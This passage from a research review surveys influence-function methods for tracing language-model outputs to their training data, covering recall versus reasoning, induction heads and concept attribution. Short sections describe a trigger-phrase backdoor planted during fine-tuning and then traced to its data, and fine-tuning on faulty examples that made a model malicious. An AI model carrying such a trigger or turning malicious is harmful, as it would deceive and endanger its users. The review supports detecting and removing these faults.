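*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest comparison of reasoning with recall. It studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model got 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. Some reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. The others asked one model for the result of a two-step calculation, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the other model for the solution of a simple equation. The models wrote out their steps, and the researchers measured influence on the whole response.

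Ranking the entire training set for one question would take about as much compute as the original training. Ruis and colleagues therefore used EK-FAC to rank a sample of 5 million 512-token documents, drawn evenly from the course of training.

They first tested whether these rankings predict the effect of removing data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed 2,000 and trained again. Accuracy was 57% after random removal, 43% after removing the examples ranked highest by gradient similarity alone, without the Hessian, and 38% after removing those EK-FAC ranked highest. This supports using EK-FAC to study fine-tuning on a small dataset, but the main study applied it to pretraining, which is much longer.

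The answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%, for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. When the smaller model named the world's tallest mountain, the most influential document was a list of trivia questions that included this one and its answer. For reasoning questions, the researchers also counted cases where separate documents each contained one of the steps, but still found answers for only two of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's.

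Many documents had a similar influence on different problems of the same type. For the smaller model, the influence scores for pairs of slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.06 for pairs of factual questions. Documents that showed how to calculate a slope in code or mathematical notation were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. One worksheet on the order of operations was in the top 10 for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

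Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models approach these problems by drawing on documents that demonstrate the procedure, which is unlike retrieval. They don't claim that models never retrieve a solution.

### Does broad influence mean a general procedure?

The sample may have missed documents that contained the solutions. Suppose the full training data had a trillion tokens, so that the sample held one document in 400. If 100 documents contained the solution to a problem, there would be a 78% chance that none of them was in the sample. But the sample could have missed factual answers in the same way, and the researchers did find those. They also looked for solutions elsewhere in the sample. For the smaller model, they found 43 documents with the answer to a reasoning step, and 9 of these ranked in the top 0.02% for the question. For facts, 35 of the 73 documents with the answer ranked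 that high. So documents containing the answer to a reasoning step do seem to matter less than documents containing a fact, but the difference is smaller than "almost never" suggests.

The correlations may also come partly from shared wording. The larger model's answers to two slope questions were identical apart from the numbers, and their influence scores had a correlation of 0.89. For two answers by the smaller model that had the same steps but different line breaks, the correlation was 0.55. As a control, Ruis and colleagues told the model a line's slope and then asked for it. These control questions look like slope problems but need no calculation, and in the smaller model one of them had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the real slope questions. However, two control questions with similar wording had a correlation of 0.38 with each other.

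To separate procedure from such effects, the researchers took each type of problem and found its highest correlation with questions outside that group. They then counted how many of the 190 pairs within the group had a higher correlation.

| Type of problem | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 |
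| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |

Ruis and colleagues accept that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation for linear equations. The case for a shared procedure is strongest for slopes, but even there, most of each answer consists of the formula and the set phrases around it. A model could have memorized those and still needed to fill in the numbers. The correlation would then show that the model has learned the written method, but not how it works out each subtraction. In Haiku, even a step as small as 6 + 9 seems to use a stored entry.

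Ruis and colleagues also ranked only pretraining documents, although they used fine-tuned models to produce the answers. They argue that fine-tuning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. But fine-tuning data often contains worked mathematics solutions, and OLMoTrace found a line of OLMo's working in such data. If Command R had memorized a solution during fine-tuning, the ranking could not have shown it. The calculation also covered only the MLP parameters, although attention may help solve these problems.

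Near-copies are a more basic difficulty. If 1,000 pages contain almost the same solution, removing one leaves 999, so each page has little influence even if the model depends entirely on the group. Adding up the individual scores doesn't solve this, because two near-duplicates can each look highly influential even though training on both has about the same effect as training on one (*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, 2026). Repeated text is also what a model is most likely to memorize. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) gives examples from a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model fine-tuned on questions and answers. The model scored 0.499 for overlap with the reference answer on a question that had near-duplicates in the training data, 0.086 on a question it had seen once, and 0.062 on one it had never seen.

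Weak influence from many documents is consistent with both recall and a general procedure. In the 35B model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts, although this may be noise. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it. If so, influence spread across many documents could be a sign of recall.

The correlation between problems with different numbers is harder to explain by near-copies of particular solutions. A thousand pages stating that 74 − 73 = 1 would not obviously help a model calculate 64 − 20. Near-copies of the general method could produce the correlation, but a model that learned the method from them would still have to apply it to the new numbers. The slope result is therefore the best part of the argument, provided that the rankings identify the right documents.

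### A test in which the sources are known

Sindlinger and colleagues tested that condition. They trained one model on the full training data and another after removing every sentence they could find with a certain property, then selected test items that only the first model got right. An influence function should rank the removed sentences highly for those items. They used GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and compared K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity.

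The properties were four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each fact, the researchers removed every sentence that named both entities (here, "Warsaw" and "Poland"). They also removed sentences that named only one of them, unless that name was very common.

Filtering had much less effect on facts than on most of the grammar. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, the largest model's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For facts with enough support in Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. By these percentages, the full model had learned about 660 facts, and about 400 of them survived the removal of their sentences. Retraining experiments on other facts have also found that many answers survive such removal.

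The filtered model lost 261 facts but, by the same arithmetic, gained about 160 that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues think that removing some names made other questions easier. For example, a model trained without sentences about Warsaw would be less likely to name it instead of Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. They trained only one model per condition, so chance may also explain some of the losses. If so, no method could find sentences responsible for those facts, and the scores below understate how well influence functions work.

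On average, the influence functions gave higher scores to the removed sentences than to other text, but the top of each ranking contained both. For each test item, the researchers counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property in question.

| Property | Best share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (not "all cars") | 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative; word order in "which" questions | up to 51% |
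| "The boy hurt himself" (not "herself") | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on mixed public text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

The 26% figure is far better than chance, since a random choice from about 5 million sentences would hardly ever find one that states a particular fact. Still, most of the top-ranked sentences for a fact did not state it. For the Wikipedia model ranked with K-FAC, 66% named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

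Some of these sentences may have helped the model even though they don't state the fact. Training on many sentences about Paris makes a model more likely to output "Paris", which can be enough for it to choose that answer from a list. For the grammar tests, many of the other top sentences contained related constructions. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn to produce "the boy hurt himself". Influence rankings therefore seem to mix direct statements with indirect support, and the proportions depend on the subject.

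Sindlinger and colleagues compared these methods with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. BM25 found the reflexive sentences perfectly and matched the best influence function on "which" questions, but did worse on the other two patterns and on facts. The main test on facts put keyword search at a disadvantage because it ranked sentences by the difference in score between a correct statement and a wrong one, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany". These differ only in the country name, so a keyword search can use only that name. BM25 did much better when it used just the correct statement. Sindlinger and colleagues also note that the TrackStar study found keyword search better at locating documents that state a fact.

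The absence of a solution from Command R's top 500 documents is therefore only moderate evidence that the model didn't recall it, because influence functions can miss the relevant text even for facts that a model loses when that text is removed. But the evaluation used much smaller models and looked at the top ten sentences rather than the top 500 documents. If influence becomes more abstract as models get larger, the proportions could be quite different in a 35-billion-parameter model.

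### Choosing which change to estimate

Two influence methods can disagree without either being inaccurate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, point out that every influence score depends on three choices: the behavior to measure, the change to the training data, and how the model would respond to that change. Removing a document and retraining is one combination, and taking a single extra training step on it is another.

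They demonstrated this with a simple image classifier for which they could calculate the effects accurately. Removing an example produced different rankings from giving it extra weight. The response that the inverse Hessian predicts was almost uncorrelated with the effect of a single training step. A better approximation of the Hessian would not remove these differences, because the methods estimate different things.

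The choice of which behavior to measure matters most when comparing recall with reasoning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions. They had corrupted some training examples with wrong answers and others with explanations that didn't match the question, and they used influence methods to try to find each kind. Methods based on the answer token's score, or on its lead over the highest-scoring alternative, reached 0.64 to 0.94 at finding the wrong answers, where 1 is perfect. Methods based on the loss on the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13. The order was reversed for the mismatched explanations, where plain gradient similarity scored 0.596 using the loss on the explanation and 0.242 using the answer's lead.

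In another test, they taught the model to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appeared in certain contexts. They got the best ranking of training examples by measuring the answer token with TracIn, which compares gradients at several points during training. When they removed the top 10% of examples in this ranking and retrained the model, the rate of triggered wrong answers fell from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy. So measuring a well-chosen behavior can identify data that a model depends on, at least in fine-tuning.

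Ruis and colleagues measured the loss on the whole response, which for a slope problem is mostly explanation. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that ranking documents by their influence on this loss should favor those that teach the explanation and may miss those that supply the final number. Measuring influence on each number separately would better test whether the model recalled the sums. For the Dallas question, the equivalent is to measure how far "Austin" leads the next most likely city, rather than the loss on a whole sentence about Texas.

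### Evidence in a few tokens

A document's score also combines many tokens, most of them unrelated to the answer. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented knowledge, such as functions that always return the same value. They knew which documents taught each fact, so they could measure recall, the share of a fact's N source documents that appear in the top N of a ranking.

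As the number of documents expressing the same fact in different words rose from 1 to 50, the recall of EK-FAC fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the recall of TRAK, another gradient method, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. This is direct evidence that repetition can make the sources of an answer harder to find. Documents that imitated the wording of the question but contained irrelevant facts reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. Keyword search did well throughout because each fact had distinctive names.

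Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the ordinary next-token loss. If the model gives a training token the probability p, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p ÷ (1 − p))

The factor 1 − p gives very little weight to tokens that the model predicts confidently. When the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.5, which is 50 times as large. A token that states the fact may therefore count for very little because the model has learned it well.

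The remedy is to use the second gradient, without the factor, and to average only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting, plain gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. The new gradient alone raised it to 0.35, keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, and using both raised it to 1.00. On a separate set of facts, the researchers removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Their changes increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 30% to 46% with EK-FAC, and from 8% to 40% with TRAK, for which they changed only the gradient. The improved rankings therefore found documents that had more effect on the model's accuracy, as well as documents that stated the right facts.

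This suggests a bias in the Command R study. A model that answers 7 − 4 correctly is probably very confident of the 3, so that token would add little to the gradient of the response compared with the less predictable wording around it. Documents that contain the sum could score low for the same reason. Documents with similar wording would then rank higher, whether the model had memorized the sum or calculated it. Nobody has yet repeated the study with the corrected gradient, so the size of this effect is unknown. Many of the factual questions were about obscure subjects, where the model may have been less confident and the effect weaker.

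### Ranking kinds of text instead of single documents

Errors in individual scores matter less if researchers group documents and compare the groups. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this for OLMo3-7B after finding TrackStar's scores for single documents too noisy. They sorted part of the model's training data into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and added up the influence within each group.

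Clearly different parts of the training data influenced the model's answers to questions about social situations and to questions about science. The researchers checked this with unlearning, further training meant to make a model forget chosen text. Making the model forget influential text about literature harmed its performance on the social questions more than making it forget random documents on the same topic. The check also worked on two other open models, although the influential groups of text differed between models and corpora.

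Grouping documents suits the claim by Ruis and colleagues that worked examples and code support mathematical reasoning, because that claim is about kinds of text. It is less useful for explaining a single answer. A group as broad as travel articles would contain both pages that pair Dallas with Austin and pages that only place Dallas in Texas, which an investigator needs to tell apart.

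## Joining training-data evidence to a circuit

An influence score for a whole answer combines everything the model did to produce it, including how it worded the answer. If a circuit study has identified one component, an investigator can ask the narrower question of which training text made that component work as it does. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly for induction heads, which copy text from earlier in the prompt.

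### What an induction head does

Attention heads are the units that make up an attention layer. Barez and colleagues explain induction heads with the sequence A B C A B. At the second B, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first B and raises the probability of C. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records the preceding token at each position. Induction heads only copy, but the procedure they follow is general, because both heads also work on random tokens. The model can therefore continue a sequence that was not in its training data.

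The ability appears abruptly. Induction heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training in the models where researchers first described them. Barez and colleagues point out that disabling a head in a finished model shows only that the model depends on it at that stage. To find out what made the head form, or what its formation led to, researchers have to change the training.

### Replacing the answer with a component's function

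Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapt the influence formula to a single component. They replace the answer's loss with a probe, which scores how well the component does its job, and restrict the calculation to the component's own parameters:

component influence = −(probe gradient × inverse Hessian × document gradient)

The formula has a minus sign because a good component has a high probe score, whereas a good answer has a low loss. A positive result still means that the document supported the component. Suppose a component has one parameter, with a curvature of 4. If raising the parameter increases the probe score (gradient 2) and lowers a document's loss (gradient −1), the document's influence is −(2 × ¼ × −1) = 0.5.

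The probe for induction heads uses repeated blocks of random tokens. When a token has occurred before, the correct continuation is the token that followed it last time. The probe measures how much the head's output directly raises that continuation's score. Because the tokens are random, a head can't do well by recognizing familiar phrases.

The formula counts only a document's direct effect on the component. A document might strengthen the previous-token head, and so help the induction head, without getting a high score.

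### Removing and adding influential text

Chen and colleagues tested their rankings on four Pythia models, whose training text and its order are public. In the smallest, which has 14 million parameters, the strongest induction head forms within a span of 1,000 training steps. They scored all 1,024,000 training sequences from those steps and selected the top 100,000. They then repeated the training, once ignoring the selected sequences and once adding extra copies of them shortly before the head normally appears.

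Ignoring the sequences either suppressed the head or delayed it, while ignoring the same number of random sequences made almost no difference. Adding copies of the sequences made the head form sooner than adding random text did. The larger models, with up to 160 million parameters, showed the same pattern.

Random text is a weak control because it contains less repetition, so the researchers also added text with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases as the selected sequences, matched for the kind of source and for entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The selected sequences still had the largest effect, so the ranking captures more than short repeated phrases. The researchers also disabled the head at various points in training to confirm that it caused the copying.

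The top-ranked text was surprisingly uninformative. It included XML files in which long strings of code recur under different labels, LaTeX pages of mathematics that reuse the same notation, database records, and a document that just repeats "Aczg". Copying from earlier in the document helps predict such text much more than knowing which words are common in English.

To test whether structure alone was enough, Chen and colleagues had another language model describe the patterns in 2,000 top-ranked sequences and write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10–16% in the four models. Computer files may therefore account for much of the development of an induction head that copies a character's name in a story, and a corpus search for the story would not find those files.

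The researchers also ranked text for induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The top results included alphabetical word lists and numbered television episodes. They did not retrain these models, so the link to the data remains an estimate at these sizes.

### A pattern that many documents share

None of the selected documents was essential. With longer training, the models with and without them reached similar induction scores. Scores rose noticeably even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the sequences in the critical period. They conclude that the evidence for copying builds up steadily across the training data, and that influential documents mainly change how fast the head forms.

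Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, seem at first to contradict this because they almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, but they used a different method. It estimates how each token in the training text affects how freely a component's parameters can vary without harming the model's predictions. *Structural Inference* (2025) had already used this method to link the induction circuit to repeated phrases. Wang and Murfet trained a model with 3 million parameters and changed the weight given to the tokens most strongly linked to the circuit. When these tokens had zero weight, induction heads hardly formed in any of four training runs. When their weight was doubled or quadrupled, the heads formed sooner.

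The results probably differ because the experiments left different amounts of repetition. Ignoring a tenth of the sequences, or even a random 95%, leaves many other repeated phrases to learn from. Wang and Murfet removed the learning signal from such phrases wherever they occurred. So induction heads seem to need text with repeated phrases, but not any particular documents.

Wang and Murfet also changed which of two mechanisms a model learned. They trained small transformers to judge whether sequences of parentheses were correctly nested. The models could judge every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting, because no example had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "))((". On sequences like that, which a model can judge correctly only by checking the nesting, the models averaged 31% accuracy. After the researchers added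 sequences that were almost nested to the training data, all 100 retrained models learned to count, and accuracy fell to 0.4%. Adding sequences with almost equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses raised it to 49.7%.

The second change worked for a different reason than they had planned. They had chosen the sequences to make the counting rule more complex to represent, but by their measure, the sequences mostly made the nesting rule simpler. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes the same general point that when a change to the data has the desired effect, the explanation that motivated it may still be wrong.

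### Tracing a concept

Many features of interest in a circuit represent a concept, such as "Texas", rather than performing a simple operation like copying. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) ranks training examples by their effect on how active a chosen direction is. The direction can come from a simple classifier or a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a transcoder but reconstructs a model's activations instead of imitating a layer.

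The researchers tested this on four fine-tuning datasets. In each, half the examples were harmless and half contained a fault such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such narrow faults can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. The researchers ranked the examples by their influence on a direction for "evil", removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained Qwen2.5-7B. Another language model then scored its replies for malice. On all four datasets, removing examples by concept influence reduced malice more than removing them by ordinary influence on a reply.

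The two rankings favored different text. For one malicious reply about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and privacy, ordinary influence ranked training examples about legal terms and tax relief highly, while concept influence favored examples about oppression and criminality. So choosing an internal target can reduce the effect of incidental wording, which was a problem in the study of Command R.

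A shortcut compares each example's activations directly with the chosen direction, without computing gradients. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. It did best on a set of ordinary human-written conversations, but it sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples in a dataset of faulty mathematics solutions.

For the Dallas question, the target could be the "Texas" feature when the model reads "Dallas". Kowal and colleagues have not tried this and name circuits as future work. Their experiments cover only fine-tuning, with thousands of candidate examples. They tested the rankings mainly by the retrained model's behavior, so a successful removal does not prove that the chosen direction caused the change.

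### Tracing a rule for refusing requests

Sometimes nobody has found the circuit for a behavior. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, substitute a formula that predicts the behavior from features. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they used 75 features to predict how likely the model is to begin its reply with "I can't":

predicted log-probability of refusal = sum over features of (weight × activation)

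They then used 200 fine-tuning examples, half refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. For each, they took one training step and estimated how the weights in the formula would change. The weights can change because the features respond differently to the same requests, or because the model becomes more or less likely to refuse them. The method calculates the two effects separately.

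Some training examples had unexpected side effects. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as intended. It also strengthened the link between requests about religious and ethnic groups and refusal, and weakened the link between copyright questions and refusal.

The formula is a crude approximation of the model. On harmful requests that the model refused half the time, it correctly predicted the outcome 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it was correct 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always predicting the more common outcome. A training example could strongly affect refusals in ways the formula misses.

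The evidence from retraining is also weak. After people reviewed the flagged examples and removed those that seemed to teach the wrong thing, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 79.5% to 84.0%, or nine more correct replies out of 200, in one training run. Removing examples automatically produced only one more correct reply. Habibi and colleagues did not compare this with removing random examples, so the gain may have come from having fewer examples or a different balance of refusals and answers.

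### From a component's origin to a single answer

Knowing which training text formed a component does not show what the component did on a particular prompt. An induction head that developed largely from XML files might copy a name from a user's story, continue a list, or contribute nothing. Only an intervention on that prompt can distinguish these cases. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (Zhang, Hu and Wang, 2025) applies an influence calculation to individual prompts, using a circuit in GPT-2. But it measures the influence of the prompt's own tokens, so it doesn't identify any training text.

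A component can also serve both recall and composition. An induction head may help a model produce the second occurrence of a repeated phrase when reciting a license, and may also copy an intermediate result in a new calculation. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, new and memorized answers shared much of the same circuit. Text that taught a model to add would therefore rank highly for components involved in both, and the ranking wouldn't show whether the model had calculated or recalled a given sum.

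The ranking can depend on when researchers calculate it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) shows that a document's influence can change in size, or switch from helpful to harmful, between stages of a model's learning. A ranking from the finished model may therefore miss text that mattered when the component formed.

Errors in a feature graph and in an influence ranking also compound. Suppose the graph identifies the right feature for 80% of the steps in a circuit, and the ranking finds the right text for half of those features. Then only 40% of the steps are correctly linked to the training data.

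Worse, an error in the graph can produce training-data evidence that seems to confirm it. If a transcoder merges the two steps of the Dallas question into a single feature, as some transcoders tend to do, the text that most influences that feature may well be about Dallas and Austin. The graph and the ranking would then both suggest a shortcut, even if the model first identifies Texas.

Whole documents may also be too large a unit. Matlin and colleagues report that removing the 10% of training documents with the most influence on a small Pythia model's toxicity reduced that toxicity by at most 10%. The document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead penalized about 2% of individual tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. If removing top-ranked documents has little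 effect on a circuit, the reason may be that the relevant text is only a small part of each document.

The best-known circuits come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and only Anthropic can search or alter its training data. One response is to build a model that is easier to trace. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B so that its predictions pass through labeled concepts, and they indexed its training data. For a given output, the system can retrieve similar training text. Researchers would still have to retrain the model to show that this text caused the output.

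### Weighing a failed search

Suppose an investigator searches a model's training data for a sentence it wrote and finds no match. To judge how much this favors composition, we need to know how often a search fails for each kind of output. The following figures are invented:

- 95% of composed outputs have no match. The other 5% match some text by coincidence.
- 30% of recalled outputs have no match, for example because the model learned them from near-copies.

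The search result is about 3.2 times as likely (0.95 ÷ 0.30) if the model composed the sentence as if it recalled it. If the two explanations seemed equally likely before the search, the probability of composition is now about 76%.

Now suppose the investigator can search only half of the training data. If a recalled sentence's source is in the searchable half, the search still fails 30% of the time. If it is in the other half, the search always fails. Overall, it fails for

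0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 100% = 65%

of recalled outputs. The ratio drops to 0.95 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5, and the probability of composition is only about 60%. (Composed outputs would have slightly fewer coincidental matches too, but even with none, the ratio would be only 1.54.)

Finding a match would be much stronger evidence. In the full corpus, 70% of recalled outputs have a match, compared with 5% of composed outputs, so a match favors recall by 14 to 1. This ratio would not apply to stock phrases or one-word answers, which nearly always have a match.

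The real percentages are unknown. To measure them, researchers would need a set of outputs and know already whether the model recalled or composed each one. The percentages would differ for couplets, facts and sums.

### Why results can't simply be multiplied

Suppose the investigator also tests whether the model memorized the sentence, and this test is as accurate as the search, coming back negative for 95% of composed outputs and 30% of recalled ones. Two negative results would then favor composition by about 10 to 1 (3.2 × 3.2), but only if the two tests' results are independent among composed outputs and among recalled ones.

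Multiplying the two ratios is right only if the two checks fail independently, so that 30% of 30%, or 9%, of recalled outputs escape both. But both checks may look for exact wording. If the search misses 30 out of 100 recalled sentences because they come from paraphrases, the memorization test may miss the same 30. Two negative results then favor composition by only about 3 to 1, hardly more than one negative result does. The second ratio should compare how often composed and recalled outputs test negative for memorization, counting only outputs that the search did not find.

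Other checks also share possible sources of error. Screening questions for names that appear together can miss nicknames and translations, and a retraining experiment that removes such text can miss the same ones. If researchers search the corpus to choose what to remove, any text the search misses will stay in the training data. An attribution graph and an intervention on its features both depend on the same transcoder.

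Checks add more evidence when they can fail for different reasons. A swap that copies activations between prompts needs neither a transcoder nor a corpus, so an error in searching the corpus for names would not affect its result.

### A joint protocol for an open model

An investigator could combine the checks on a two-step question in an OLMo model, whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. They should first write down what each explanation predicts, such as whether removing text about the capital of Texas would also worsen answers about Houston.

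| Step | Carried out so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Trace the circuit on many questions, swap the bridge entity in the original model, and separately block the direct path | Swaps in Gemma and Llama models, whose training data is not public |
| 2. Repeat this on questions whose two end points never appear together in the model's own training data | New questions screened with a proxy corpus or built on invented facts, but without tracing circuits |
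| 3. Search for exact and near matches, and run a matched comparison where the output is long enough | Searches and matched comparisons on OLMo 2 |
| 4. Rank training text separately for each step of the circuit and for the direct path | For induction heads in Pythia and OLMo 2, but not for a two-step factual circuit |
| 5. Retrain without the top-ranked text for one link at a time, and compare with removing similar text at random, over several runs | For induction heads in small Pythia models; for facts in OLMo 2, with text chosen by search |
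| 6. Trace the circuit again in every retrained model and repeat the swap | For induction heads, by measuring and disabling them; not for a factual circuit in a full-size model |

Lasy and colleagues combined part of step 1 with part of step 3 in their study of recited passages but did not change the training data. Their gradient-based estimates also do not always match the results of direct interventions.

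In step 5, "similar text" has to match in content as well as in number of documents. If the experiment removes pages that pair Dallas with Austin, a good control would remove pages that mention Dallas or Austin equally often but don't connect them.

Step 6 has to begin by searching for the circuit again. When Chen and colleagues changed the training data of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, one induction head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. Someone who checked only the weakened head might have concluded that the model had lost the ability. Features found in the original model may not fit the retrained one either, so each model may need its own transcoder.

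The main obstacle is that the question requires a large model. Ranking text for one head in OLMo-2-7B took 384 hours on a single high-end processor, which many research groups could manage. Training such a model repeatedly from scratch takes far more computing, and the small Pythia models used for retraining may be unable to answer two-step questions at all. It would take less computing to trace the circuit in copies of an OLMo model saved during training, find when it forms, and repeat only that part of the training with the text removed, as Nadkarni and colleagues did for simple facts.
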